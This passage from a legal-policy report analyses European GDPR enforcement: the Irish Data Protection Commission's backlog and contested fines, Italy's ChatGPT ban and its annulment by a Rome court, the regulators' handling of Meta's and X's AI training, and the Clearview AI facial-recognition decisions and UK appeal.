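| Under appeal | €4.018 billion | Meta and its services (€2.83 billion), TikTok, LinkedIn and one Irish government department |
| Not yet confirmed by a court | €127,500 | The University of Limerick and Sligo County Council |

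Without Meta's €17 million, the DPC would have collected about €3 million in eight years.

The DPC says Irish law forbids it to collect a fine while an appeal is pending. In reply to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026), it said that it considered none of the fines uncollectable and that many depended on the WhatsApp case in the EU courts. The table supports this explanation. When a company or public body does not appeal, the DPC collects the money fairly quickly. It fined the City of Dublin Education and Training Board €125,000 in June 2025 over a data breach, and a court confirmed the fine that December.

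So the uncollected billions do not show that the DPC is reluctant to enforce. But the fines offer little usable precedent so far, because over 99 percent of the money is in cases that are not final, and in some of them a court may still reject the DPC's reasoning as well as the amount.

In September 2026 the DPC imposed its newest large fine, €403 million, on Google over its use of people's location data. The inquiry had opened in February 2020 and took 79 months, more than twice as long as the WhatsApp inquiry. It arose from complaints made as far back as 2018, and Google had already changed several of its practices (The Irish Times, *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs*, 2026). By then the DPC's fines totalled about €4.5 billion, of which barely €20 million had been paid (The Irish Times, *Why it may take years for Google to pay*, 2026). Google challenged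 the eight findings in court in November (The Irish Times, *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data*, 2026).

### Ireland beside the rest of Europe

Other EU data protection authorities share Ireland's problem in a less extreme form. According to figures from a 2024 European Commission report on the GDPR, compiled by the marketing news site PPC Land, authorities across the EU receive more than 100,000 complaints a year but had opened only about 20,000 investigations on their own initiative since 2018. Nearly all had gained staff between 2020 and 2024 but still said they had too few, especially people with technical skills. Portugal's authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and imposed two fines totaling €47,000.

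Ireland differs mainly in the share of cross-border work it receives. The EDPB recorded 414 new cross-border cases across Europe in its register in 2025, while the DPC alone received 315 cross-border complaints as lead authority. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because the register also includes cases that began without a complaint.

Ireland also accounts for most of the total value of contested fines. PPC Land cites an analysis that found that nearly 40 percent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced across Europe had been annulled or were under challenge. That share looks too low, since the Irish fines under appeal alone come to more than half of the €7.1 billion.

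### Complaints written with chatbots

The queue began to grow faster in 2025. In the first months of 2026, contacts with the DPC were 60 percent above their 2024 level, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints*. Paul McDonagh-Forde, who represents the DPC in Brussels, told a conference in May 2026 that authorities across Europe were seeing the same trend. He attributed it largely to people using language models to write their complaints.

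The evidence for that cause is what staff see in the letters, since no authority has published a count of AI-written complaints. The explanation is plausible because a chatbot can turn a vague grievance into a letter citing the right articles of the GDPR in a minute, for free. The DPC says such complaints come with more documents and are often inaccurate or invalid, which slows down its staff.

The DPC's new cases rose by about 5,070 in 2025, but the number that became formal complaints rose by only about 720. Some of the additional cases went no further than a first reading, but they still took up staff time. The Court of Justice's ruling on the 77 complaints also leaves an authority little scope to refuse a letter because a chatbot wrote it, since a person with a genuine grievance is not abusing the procedure by getting help with the wording.

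The EDPB took up the problem at a meeting in Dublin on 16 and 17 July 2026, the same week it published its decision on the Belgian dismissal. It concluded that the rising number and complexity of complaints, partly due to AI, were limiting every authority's ability to do its job. The members discussed letting the authority that receives a complaint lend resources to the lead authority. They also discussed using joint operations more, in which staff from several countries investigate together. Authorities had started only five joint operations by the time of the European Commission's 2024 report. The EDPB also asked the European Commission to propose a law that would let data protection, competition and consumer regulators exchange confidential information.

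These measures would help with large investigations. They would do less about the letters, because every authority is short of staff and pooling staff does not increase their number.

### Deadlines from 2027

Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, adopted in November 2025, sets the first general time limits for cross-border GDPR investigations. An investigation should take no longer than 15 months, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases. The limit is 12 months when authorities use a simpler form of cooperation. The regulation also harmonizes the rules on which complaints are admissible and on the rights of complainants and companies to be heard. It applies only to new cases, starting on 2 April 2027.

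The limits are short compared with the time the DPC has taken in past cases. It took 24 months to send its WhatsApp draft decision to the other authorities, which would exceed the limit for an ordinary case but not for a complex one. Its TikTok draft took more than three years, which would exceed both limits.

Sunderland welcomed the regulation overall but told the IAPP that there was a "question mark" over the time limits. Meeting them could take many more staff, and the DPC did not want a deadline that "takes resources away from more proactive, interventionist work." The concern is reasonable, though a regulator has an obvious interest in asking for money before a deadline arrives. An authority with 130 people on complaints and a statutory deadline for each cross-border one would be tempted to take staff from the inquiries it opens by choice, which are the most likely to settle a new question.

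The regulation also has an early resolution procedure, which lets an authority close a complaint before the full cross-border procedure begins if the company has ended the infringement and the complainant does not object. This extends something like Ireland's practice of amicable resolution across the EU.

### What a settled complaint leaves behind

Settlement is often the best result for the person who complained. Someone who wants a copy of their messages from a closed account gets it without waiting years for a ruling. The company avoids a finding against it, and the DPC closes a file. Irish law then treats the complaint as withdrawn.

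Other people gain almost nothing from these outcomes. The DPC has not decided whether the company broke the law, so the outcome is not a decision on the merits. The EDPB publishes details of these cases, but when a note records only that a company supplied the data after the DPC intervened, other companies cannot tell whether it had been entitled to refuse. An FTC consent order is more informative because it at least comes with a complaint that can serve as a warning to other companies.

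The six cross-border complaints that the DPC decided formally in 2025 show the kind of guidance that settlements don't provide. In one, Patreon, a platform that lets creators charge their followers, argued that a request for personal data had been unclear and had gone to the wrong address. The DPC decided that an email to an ordinary support address was valid and that the time limit for responding ran from the day it arrived, a ruling that any company with a help desk can use. In another, Microsoft had deleted the files in a suspended account after the owner asked for a copy. The DPC found the deletion unlawful, reprimanded the company and ordered it to clarify its policies. In all, it found infringements in four of the six cases and imposed no fines.

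Only six of the 208 closed complaints ended in a decision, though more may follow, since the DPC sent 88 provisional decisions to the other authorities in 2025. Deciding every complaint would not be sensible, because the queue would grow much faster and repeated rulings on matters such as late replies to access requests would add nothing to the law. Settlement becomes a problem when a company repeatedly settles the same kind of complaint and so never receives a ruling on a practice that affects millions of people.

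An authority can prevent this by looking for patterns in its complaints and opening an inquiry on its own initiative. The DPC did this with the dating app Tinder in February 2020. In October 2026 it found that MTCH, which runs Tinder in Europe, had breached its GDPR obligations, according to The Irish Times' *Tinder challenges €11m DPC fine in High Court* (2026). The EDPB's *Irish Data Protection Commission fines MTCH EUR 11 million* lists the case under the right of access, the most common subject of complaints in Ireland. The DPC took 80 months to reach its decision, which MTCH challenged within weeks.

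## Italy's ChatGPT ban, fine and annulment

In March 2023, ten days after a leak of users' data, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, banned ChatGPT from processing the data of people in Italy. It could act alone because ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, had no establishment in the EU and therefore no lead authority. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, 19 months after the ban, much faster than the Irish authority had been with WhatsApp. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law.

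### From the leak to the ban

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations instead of their own. OpenAI later confirmed that the bug could also have exposed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' payment cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, opened an inquiry after reading about the bug in the press. Its decision imposing the fine, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), describes the following months in detail.

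The inquiry soon went beyond the bug. The Garante suspected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on personal data and had not told people that it was doing so. ChatGPT also gave false information about real people and did not check users' ages, although OpenAI offered it only to people over 13. On 30 March the Garante's president issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy.

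On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met nine conditions. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven, and ChatGPT returned to Italy that day, 29 days after the ban.

| What the Garante required | Deadline in 2023 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how it trains on people's data, and show the notice before users register | 30 April | Published a privacy policy and linked to it from the home, log-in and registration pages |
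| Let users and non-users object to the use of their data | 30 April | Added an online form for objections and deletion, and an opt-out from training |
| Let people correct false information about them, or delete it if correction is impossible | 30 April | Took requests by email or the same form, and kept researching correction |
| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data | 30 April | Switched to legitimate interests |
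| Ask users' ages and keep out minors | 30 April | Blocked under-13s and had older teenagers confirm a parent's consent |
| Introduce real age verification | Plan by 31 May, system by 30 September | Chose an outside company, Yoti, to check ages |
| Run an information campaign in the main Italian media | 15 May | Placed notices in two newspapers |

Any company training a chatbot on its customers' messages could learn from the condition about the contract, as early as April 2023, that the Garante would not accept the contract as a legal justification. The Garante let OpenAI choose between consent and legitimate interests, and OpenAI chose legitimate interests, so it did not have to ask every user for permission. Whether legitimate interests were a sufficient basis remained unresolved.

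The last two conditions caused trouble after the service returned. OpenAI listed several ways to verify ages, including Italy's public digital identity system, and pointed out that Europe had no common position on the matter. The Garante replied that the company had to choose. Yoti's methods included estimating a user's age from a selfie, with an error of 1.79 years.

OpenAI and the Garante disagreed more sharply over the campaign. On 15 May La Repubblica published an interview with Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, and OpenAI bought space in that newspaper and in La Stampa. Three days later the Garante objected that OpenAI had not agreed the content with it beforehand, which the order required it to do. OpenAI then offered messages on national radio and television. In June the Garante decided that the plans fell short of its expectations and refused to let OpenAI use the authority's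 logo.

### The fine and the move to Ireland

Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states followed Italy and opened investigations in the spring of 2023, the law professor Theodore Christakis writes in *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026). The Polish case began with a complaint from a security researcher, Lukasz Olejnik, about false biographical details. In April 2023 the EDPB set up a ChatGPT taskforce to coordinate the investigations.

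The taskforce's report of May 2024 offered only "preliminary views." One was that a company cannot excuse noncompliance by arguing that compliance is technically impossible, an argument developers of language models are often tempted to make about their models' false statements. In a footnote on OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary, the taskforce said that national authorities should transfer their pending cases to the lead authority if an infringement was still continuing.

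OpenAI had set up the subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland, on 24 March 2023, four days after the leak and six days before the ban. An establishment under the GDPR requires real activity through stable arrangements, so registering a company is not enough by itself. On 15 February 2024 Ireland's DPC formally recognized OpenAI Ireland as OpenAI's EU establishment, and so became OpenAI's lead authority.

The Garante had charged OpenAI on 26 January 2024, 20 days before 15 February. That left little time to finish the case, because OpenAI had a right to reply, which it did in writing in March and at a hearing in April. The Garante then sent Ireland the file on violations it considered ongoing and kept those it considered to have ended before 15 February.

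In its decision of 2 November 2024, the Garante found that OpenAI:

- had not notified it of the data breach of 20 March 2023;
- had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training its models before it began;
- had given people too little information in its privacy policy;
- had no system for verifying users' ages;
- had not carried out the information campaign that the Garante ordered in April 2023.

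Besides the fine, the Garante ordered a new six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content it would approve in advance.

The finding on legal basis mattered most to other AI developers, but it was narrow. The Garante faulted OpenAI for not having identified a basis in time. The first draft of the impact assessment that OpenAI sent the regulator was dated 24 February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's launch. A developer could have avoided this finding by writing down its reasoning before training, even if the reasoning was poor. The Irish High Court later upheld a similar finding against TikTok. Neither case settles whether a company may train a model on personal data it collects from the web.

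Christakis had doubts about the size of the fine but found the violations hard to dispute. Chiara (2025) asked in the subtitle of *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* whether the fine was the last episode of the saga.

### One ground out of ten

OpenAI appealed to the Court of Rome, and the appeal automatically suspended the campaign. On 21 March 2025 the court also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million. The Garante later removed its decision from its website, though copies survive elsewhere.

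Judge Damiana Colla, sitting alone, annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. OpenAI had raised ten grounds: two on the Garante's competence, one on whether the GDPR applied to OpenAI at ChatGPT's launch, five against the individual findings, and two against the penalties. Colla decided only the first, that Ireland alone was competent, and held that this made it unnecessary to consider the others (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026). OpenAI had asked the court to strike out the fine and the campaign, but Colla annulled the whole decision, including the five findings.

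The GDPR does not specify what happens if a company gains its first EU establishment while a case against it is pending. Colla filled the gap with Opinion 8/2019, which the EDPB had adopted in July 2019 at the request of the French and Swedish authorities. The EDPB advised that such a company should benefit from the one-stop shop from then on, and that the authority handling the case should transfer it to the new lead authority unless it had already made a final decision. Colla acknowledged that the opinion, as soft law, does not bind courts, but treated it as an authoritative guide. Since the Garante had not reached a final decision by 15 February 2024, it should have sent the entire case to Dublin.

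The Garante answered that the opinion covered only violations that were still continuing. It relied on a paragraph about the opinion's subject, where the EDPB wrote that the questions it was addressing "mainly" concerned infringements of a continuing or continuous nature. Colla read this as a remark about which cases are most common, not a limit on the opinion's scope. In her view, most cases involving a change of establishment concern continuing violations because a company is more likely to move during a long violation than a short one, but the same rule applies to finished violations if the authority has not yet decided the case.

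She is right that "mainly" does not mean "only." But the EDPB also wrote in that paragraph that infringements must extend over some time for a change of establishment to arise, which sounds more like a requirement than a description of most cases. The taskforce had likewise mentioned only continuing infringements in its May 2024 footnote. The Garante's division of the case was therefore at least a reasonable reading of what the European authorities had published, and nobody had told it that this reading was wrong.

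Colla had better arguments that did not depend on the word. One was that lawyers often disagree about whether a violation is over. OpenAI's failure to report the leak is an example. Companies normally have 72 hours to notify the authority after learning of a breach, so the violation may have been complete when the deadline passed, or may have lasted as long as OpenAI stayed silent. If the answer decides which authority is in charge, a company cannot know in advance who may fine it.

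Another argument against the Garante's test was that a court would have to study the violations before deciding whether the authority was competent, when courts normally settle competence first. The test could also split one company's conduct between several authorities, as it had in this case.

Both sides had also invoked the principle that the law in force at the time governs an act. The Garante argued that the relevant time was when OpenAI committed the violations, while OpenAI argued that it was when the Garante issued its decision. Colla thought the principle irrelevant, because the facts about OpenAI's establishment had changed in between but the law had not. She noted that other authorities had opened cases over the same conduct and then sent their files to Dublin.

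The judgment is weakest on the fifth finding. The Garante ordered OpenAI to run a campaign in Italian media when it was undisputedly competent to do so, then penalized the company for disobeying. On Colla's reasoning, the Irish authority would be the one to penalize OpenAI for not running the campaign in Italy. The GDPR's one-stop shop has an exception for matters that substantially affect people in only one country, which arguably covers this finding. Colla listed that exception with the others and dismissed them all in one sentence.

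She also cited two rulings of the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court. Both allowed the Garante to act against companies that operated through an Italian company or a stable organization in Italy, and she pointed out that OpenAI had neither. Taken literally, her reasoning would prevent the Garante from fining any foreign company without an Italian office. Yet she had written that the Garante lawfully opened its case in January 2024, when OpenAI had no Italian office either.

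### Can any authority still judge the launch?

The court published its reasons on 28 May 2026. A week later, Christakis and Giulio Monga (2026) objected in *Establish, Then Escape?* that Colla had explained why the Garante lost its competence, but not how the Irish authority could have acquired competence over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. They doubt that the Irish authority acquired it. If they are right, then on 15 February 2024 every authority whose residents used ChatGPT at its launch lost the power to act, and no authority gained it.

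The wording of the GDPR supports them. A lead authority is competent for "cross-border processing," which the regulation defines as processing in the context of a company's establishments in the EU. By the court's own account, OpenAI had no such establishment before its Irish subsidiary was recognized, so its processing did not fit the definition. The deadline for reporting the leak passed on about 23 March 2023, the day before OpenAI registered the subsidiary. Colla quoted the definition in full but did not apply it to the launch period.

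However, the EDPB wrote in Opinion 8/2019 that a transferred case continues before the new lead authority, with the other authorities cooperating as usual. That would make little sense if the new lead authority could not judge conduct from before the transfer. The EDPB also chose the date of the final decision as the cut-off partly to reduce the risk that no authority would consider itself in charge. On this view there is no gap, because Ireland inherits the whole case, including the earlier conduct.

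If that reply is correct, the rule has clear advantages. Everyone can check when an authority issued its final decision, and the company deals with one regulator instead of more than two dozen, each with its own view of the same launch. But Opinion 8/2019 cannot give the Irish authority a power it lacks under the GDPR. If the DPC fined OpenAI for the launch, the company could invoke the definition of cross-border processing in an Irish court, and the rule would no longer provide the legal certainty that Colla wanted.

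Christakis and Monga also worry that the Roman court's reasoning could encourage companies from outside the EU to launch products without an EU office, wait until national authorities have nearly finished their cases, and then establish themselves in the country of their choice. They point to DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot maker, which about a dozen authorities are investigating separately. Under that reasoning, if DeepSeek had a recognized EU subsidiary, all of those cases would end before a final decision.

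OpenAI's dates do not show such a plan, since it registered the Irish company before the Garante took any step against it. A company would also have to move real activity to the EU, which is expensive, and would then face a permanent regulator there. Even so, €15 million is small compared with the value of the European market, and an authority that must hear the company before fining it cannot issue the fine before the company obtains a recognition letter.

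Christakis and Monga suggest asking the Court of Justice, which could settle the matter. Colla did not refer a question to it and, as a judge of first instance, had no duty to. The Court of Cassation, whose decisions cannot be appealed further in Italy, would normally have to refer a doubtful point of EU law.

### The appeal and the Irish file

It is unclear whether the Garante has appealed. The day after the judgment, it declined to comment until it had seen the court's reasons. In early June, PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) still described an appeal to the Court of Cassation as possible. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) lists no appeal after the annulment.

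Even less is public about what the DPC has done with the files from Italy and the other countries. According to Christakis, no authority other than the Garante had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period by March 2026. He remembers an official from another country saying on a call shortly after the Italian fine that that country's decision on OpenAI was ready and would appear imminently, but it had still not appeared.

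The DPC's known dealings with OpenAI have instead been through supervision, in which companies voluntarily show it a product and it comments on the design. The Data Protection Commission's *Global Awards Entry Form 2025* (2025), a submission for a privacy award, reports that the DPC made 97 recommendations to companies about their AI products before launch and names OpenAI among the recipients. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) calls the arrangement a "quasi-regulatory sandbox" and distinguishes it from formal inquiries.

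Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that Cathal Ryan, a deputy commissioner, told a conference in May 2026 that the DPC had dealt with companies over about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. AI accounted for a quarter of all its contacts with companies, and 79 percent of those AI contacts concerned generative AI. Supervision may well prevent more harm than a fine that arrives two years later, but outsiders cannot see which of the 97 recommendations OpenAI received or which ones it followed.

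### Meta's pause and the EDPB's opinion

The best-documented result of this approach is that Meta changed its plan for training AI. In March 2024 the company told the DPC that it intended to train its language model on public content that adults in Europe had posted on Facebook and Instagram. After intensive talks, Meta agreed in June to pause the plan. It resumed training in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object, measures to strip identifying details from the data, and filters on the model's output. In Christakis's view, these conditions bore little resemblance to Meta's original proposal.

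During the pause, the DPC asked the EDPB for an opinion so that all the national authorities would answer the main legal questions the same way. In December 2024 the EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024, which dealt with three problems.

The first question was whether a trained model still contains personal data. If it does not, the GDPR does not apply to the model. The EDPB declined to assume that a model is anonymous just because it stores numerical parameters instead of text. The developer must show that the likelihood of obtaining data about people in the training set, whether by extraction or through ordinary queries, is insignificant.

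The EDPB accepted that legitimate interests can justify training, subject to a three-step test. First, the interest must be lawful, real and clearly stated. Second, the developer must need the personal data to pursue that interest, so a company that could do the job with less data fails. Third, people's rights must not outweigh the interest, which depends partly on whether they could reasonably have expected the use. Someone who posted on a public page in 2010 may not have expected the post to be used to train a chatbot. Safeguards such as an unconditional right to object can tip the balance in the company's favor.

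The remaining question was whether a model could be used lawfully if its developer had trained it unlawfully. If the model still contains personal data, the earlier violation may affect whether later use is lawful. Another company that deploys such a model should first check whether the developer obtained the data lawfully, and how thoroughly it should check depends on the risk. If the developer made the model truly anonymous before deploying it, the earlier violation does not make its later operation unlawful.

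The EDPB's opinion provides more legal guidance than the Garante's fine would have, even if the fine had survived. Every authority has a reason to follow it, and it applies to any developer. But the EDPB was not judging anyone's conduct, and it left each authority to apply the tests case by case. Whether Meta's interests outweighed those of its users therefore remains undecided, and no court has reviewed the opinion in that context. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) let Meta go ahead without issuing a decision that the training was lawful. It conceded in its *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), published the week before the training resumed, that aspects of applying the GDPR to this technology remained complex.

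### X's undertaking and the promise on private messages

In August 2024 the DPC asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop X, the social network formerly called Twitter, from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, a chatbot made by its sister company xAI. This was the first time any lead authority had used such powers over AI. X agreed to suspend the use of the posts, and in September it made the undertaking permanent, which ended the proceedings.

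That took about a month. The High Court never ruled on whether the training was unlawful, because X had given the DPC what it asked for. The undertaking covered posts that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024 and did not settle what X could do with other posts. In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully used public posts to train Grok (Mondaq, *DPC Launches Investigation Into X's Data Usage For AI Training*), starting again on a legal question that it could have put to a judge eight months earlier.

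The newest example dates from 4 December 2026 and concerns AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf and may need access to the user's email or direct messages. Several companies had planned to train their models on what their agents found there. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that those companies had committed not to do so. It pointed out that people who write to someone with an agent are unlikely to know about the agent. Some companies also promised not to train on special category data, such as health information, though talks on this continue.

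| Intervention | What changed in practice | What remains undecided in law |
|---|---|---|
| Garante's ban on ChatGPT, 2023 | Privacy notice, opt-out and age question within 29 days | Whether legitimate interests justified the training |
| DPC's talks with Meta, 2024 to 2025 | Pause of almost a year, then more safeguards | Whether Meta's training is lawful |
| DPC's court action against X, 2024 | X stopped using one set of posts within days | Whether using those posts was unlawful |
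| DPC's talks on AI agents, 2026 | Companies dropped plans to train on private messages | Whether a court would agree with the DPC |

In one respect the statement on agents is more useful to other companies than Meta's pause or X's undertaking. As well as reporting what the companies had agreed to, the DPC declared that training on private communications "is not compliant with the GDPR." It did not name the companies in the talks or limit the declaration to them. Rivals planning the same thing therefore learned the DPC's position within weeks of the DPC raising the matter.

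But the DPC gave little legal reasoning for its position, and its short public statement is not legally binding. The DPC did not discuss, for instance, whether its position would change if everyone in a conversation had consented. A company that disagrees has no decision to appeal. To get a ruling from a judge, it would have to go ahead with the training and wait for the DPC to bring a case.

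## Clearview AI before several European authorities

Clearview AI, a New York company founded in 2017, copies photographs of faces from websites and social networks and sells police forces a tool for searching them. A customer uploads a picture of an unknown person, and the software returns matching photographs with links to the pages they came from. Clearview has no establishment in the EU and therefore no lead authority, so each national authority could decide for its own territory. The UK authority applied nearly the same rules because the UK kept the GDPR's text in its own law after leaving the EU. Between 2021 and 2024, seven authorities ruled on almost identical facts, and all found against the company.

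| Authority | Date | Main findings | Sanction | Court challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | January 2021 | Unlawful biometric code of one complainant's face | Order to delete the code, no fine | None reported |
| Italy | February 2022 | No legal basis, unlawful use of biometric data, poor transparency and access | €20 million, ban, deletion | None reported |
| UK | May 2022 | Unlawful scraping of UK residents' images | £7.5 million, ban, deletion | In the Court of Appeal |
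| Greece | July 2022 | Unlawful collection and use of biometric data | €20 million, ban, deletion | None reported |
| France | October 2022 | No legal basis, failure to respect access and erasure rights or to cooperate | €20 million, ban, deletion, then €5.2 million more | None reported |
| Austria | May 2023 | Unlawful use of one complainant's data | Order to delete the data, no fine | None reported |
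| Netherlands | May 2024 | No legal basis, unlawful use of biometric data, poor transparency and access | €30.5 million and four orders | None, Clearview filed no objection |

The Hamburg and Austrian authorities each decided one person's complaint. They ordered Clearview to deal with that person's data and imposed no fine. The other authorities examined the whole database.

The seven authorities did not reach their conclusions independently. France's CNIL used information from its European counterparts, and Italy's Garante cited the Hamburg decision and an earlier French order. Clearview also did not defend itself in every case. It sent the Garante long written replies but ignored the CNIL's order and two reminders and did not attend the hearing. The authorities' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than seven separately contested cases would be.

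### Whether the GDPR reaches a company with no European customers

The GDPR covers a company outside the EU if it offers goods or services to people in the EU, or if its processing is "related to" monitoring their behavior there. Clearview told the Garante that neither condition applied. It had closed a small number of trial accounts held by European government agencies in March 2020, and it blocked searches from European internet addresses.

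The Garante's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Clearview AI* (2022) concluded that the GDPR applied to Clearview on both grounds for companies outside the EU, offering services to people in the Union and monitoring their behaviour. Swedish police had used the software, and until March 2021 Clearview's privacy policy had promised safeguards in line with the GDPR and told European residents how to complain to their national authority. Clearview removed these passages after the Garante sent its first questions and before answering them.

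The Garante's argument about services is the weaker one. The rule concerns services offered to people in the EU, and Clearview objected that it had never given private individuals a trial account. The Garante pointed out that the terms of use had defined users broadly, not only as the police, but it did not show that any private person in Europe had used the service.

The CNIL's *Restricted Committee Deliberation No. SAN-2022-019 of 17 October 2022 concerning CLEARVIEW AI* (2022) relied on monitoring alone. Clearview had argued in Italy that monitoring means following a person over time, whereas its tool, like Google, gives a snapshot of what is online. The CNIL reasoned that monitoring did not need to be Clearview's purpose, since the law requires only a connection to it. A search result gathers someone's photographs and the addresses of the pages where they appeared, which can reveal social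 media accounts, a job, habits or opinions. The CNIL regarded this as a behavioral profile. Because Clearview keeps adding images, a customer who repeats a search can also see how the profile changes.

The CNIL went further and described posting a photograph as behavior in itself. That reasoning alone would make almost any collection of online photographs a form of monitoring, although the European guidelines that the CNIL quoted warn against treating all online collection as monitoring. The CNIL's stronger argument is that Clearview uses a person's face to connect scattered pictures of them.

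The Garante noted that Clearview keeps a picture even after its owner has deleted the original or made it private, so the database is an archive. It also used the comparison with Google against the company, citing the 2014 *Google Spain* judgment, in which the Court of Justice said that search results for a person's name can let users build a more or less detailed profile of that person.

### Public photographs and biometric data

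Clearview never obtained people's consent, so legitimate interests was the only legal basis it could plausibly claim. When the CNIL asked which basis it relied on, the company did not answer. The CNIL assumed that Clearview had a commercial interest and weighed this against the interests of the people in the photographs. It reasoned that people who post a picture can expect strangers to look at it, but do not expect a company they have never heard of to use it for facial recognition. The Garante reasoned similarly, adding that social networks almost always forbid scraping and that Twitter, YouTube and LinkedIn had reportedly told Clearview to stop.

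The Dutch authority decided that Clearview's business interests did not qualify as a legitimate interest, according to the Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU’s General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). Taken literally, this means there was no interest to weigh against people's rights. In October 2024 the Court of Justice held, in a case about the Dutch tennis association, that a commercial interest can be legitimate. Clearview might have used that ruling on appeal, though it would probably still have lost once a court weighed the interests as the CNIL had.

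The authorities agreed on what biometric data is but not on the charge against Clearview. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using biometric data to identify a particular person unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. An ordinary photograph becomes biometric data only when software converts the face into a code that can identify the person, as Clearview's software does with every face it collects.

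The Garante and the Dutch authority each found a separate breach of Article 9. The CNIL also called the codes biometric data, and gave this as a reason for a heavy fine, but did not find a breach of Article 9. This is probably because its order of November 2021, which Clearview had ignored, covered only the legal basis and people's rights of access and erasure.

Article 9 has an exception for data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, which a company that scrapes public profiles might invoke. The Garante explained that a company relying on this exception would still need an ordinary legal basis for using the data, and Clearview had none.

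### From no fine to €30.5 million

The €20 million fines from Italy, Greece and France match largely because of a legal limit, though they may also reflect agreement on how serious the violations were. For the most serious infringements, the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Clearview did not disclose its turnover, and the CNIL, the French authority, knew only from press reports that the company was worth about €130 million in early 2021. Without a turnover figure, the Italian and French authorities both imposed the €20 million maximum.

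The Garante divided its fine among the violations. It set €3.8 million for breaching each of three articles on basic principles, legal basis and biometric data, €2 million for each of four articles on transparency and access, and €600,000 for failing to appoint a representative in the EU.

The Dutch fine of €30.5 million is above the €20 million limit, and the alternative limit of 4 percent of turnover would reach that amount only for a company with sales of more than €760 million. The Dutch authority therefore seems to have treated some infringements as separate conduct, each with its own limit. The EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* describes the €30.5 million as a total and lists two unanswered access requests among the violations.

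The Dutch authority also faulted Clearview for continuing despite sanctions elsewhere in the EU, which it considered a sign of intent. Two years earlier, the Garante had counted Clearview's clean record as the only mitigating factor. The earlier decisions did not bind the Dutch authority, but because of them Clearview could no longer point to a clean record.

### The appeal in the UK

Clearview is known to have challenged only one of the seven decisions in court, the UK's. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority, fined Clearview £7.5 million. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the ICO also ordered the company to delete the data it had obtained from UK residents and banned it from adding more from public sources.

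Clearview appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which first considered whether the ICO had jurisdiction over the company and ruled in October 2023 that it did not. The tribunal accepted that Clearview was within the GDPR's territorial reach, but the regulation does not apply to activities "outside the scope of Union law." Slaughter and May's *Clearview AI the First-Tier Tribunal decision provides a clearer view* explains that the tribunal put Clearview's work in this category because its clients used the searches for criminal law enforcement or national security. The tribunal therefore never considered whether the scraping was lawful.

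The Upper Tribunal reversed the ruling on 6 October 2025. According to its official summary, *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the three judges rejected both sides' readings of the exclusion. The ICO had argued that it covered every matter beyond the EU's powers. Clearview had argued that it covered a private company whose processing "intersects" with its clients' state functions, and that the ICO would otherwise breach comity, the respect that countries owe to each other's official acts. The judges limited the exclusion to activities over which EU countries have kept control, so it did not protect Clearview.

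On territorial reach, the judges agreed with the First-tier Tribunal's result but gave different reasons. They held that a company can monitor people by automatically collecting and sorting their data for later profiling, even if no person is watching and someone else does the profiling. A company is also covered if its processing is "related to" monitoring by another organization. This answers Clearview's argument in Italy that any monitoring was done by its customers.

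The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide the rest of the appeal. RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026) emphasizes that the judges had not decided whether the findings or the fine should stand. In December 2025, Clearview obtained permission to challenge the jurisdiction ruling in the Court of Appeal, which heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026.

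Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the three grounds of appeal, based on the written argument of Privacy International, a campaign group that supports the ICO in the case:

- whether Clearview itself monitors people in the UK;
- whether its processing is related to monitoring by its clients;
- whether the processing is exempt because the clients are foreign states.

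Privacy International argues that the whole appeal fails if Clearview loses on the first ground, because the company does not claim immunity for its own activities. The exemption matters only if the judges decide that Clearview's clients do the monitoring and Clearview does not.

The Court of Appeal had apparently not ruled by early December 2026. More than four years after the ICO's fine, the courts have ruled only on who may decide the case. Crane (2026) notes in *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope* that the appeal concerns the territorial reach of the EU's GDPR as well as the UK version. A ruling could therefore influence lawyers well beyond the UK, though it would not bind any authority in the EU.

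### Collecting money from abroad

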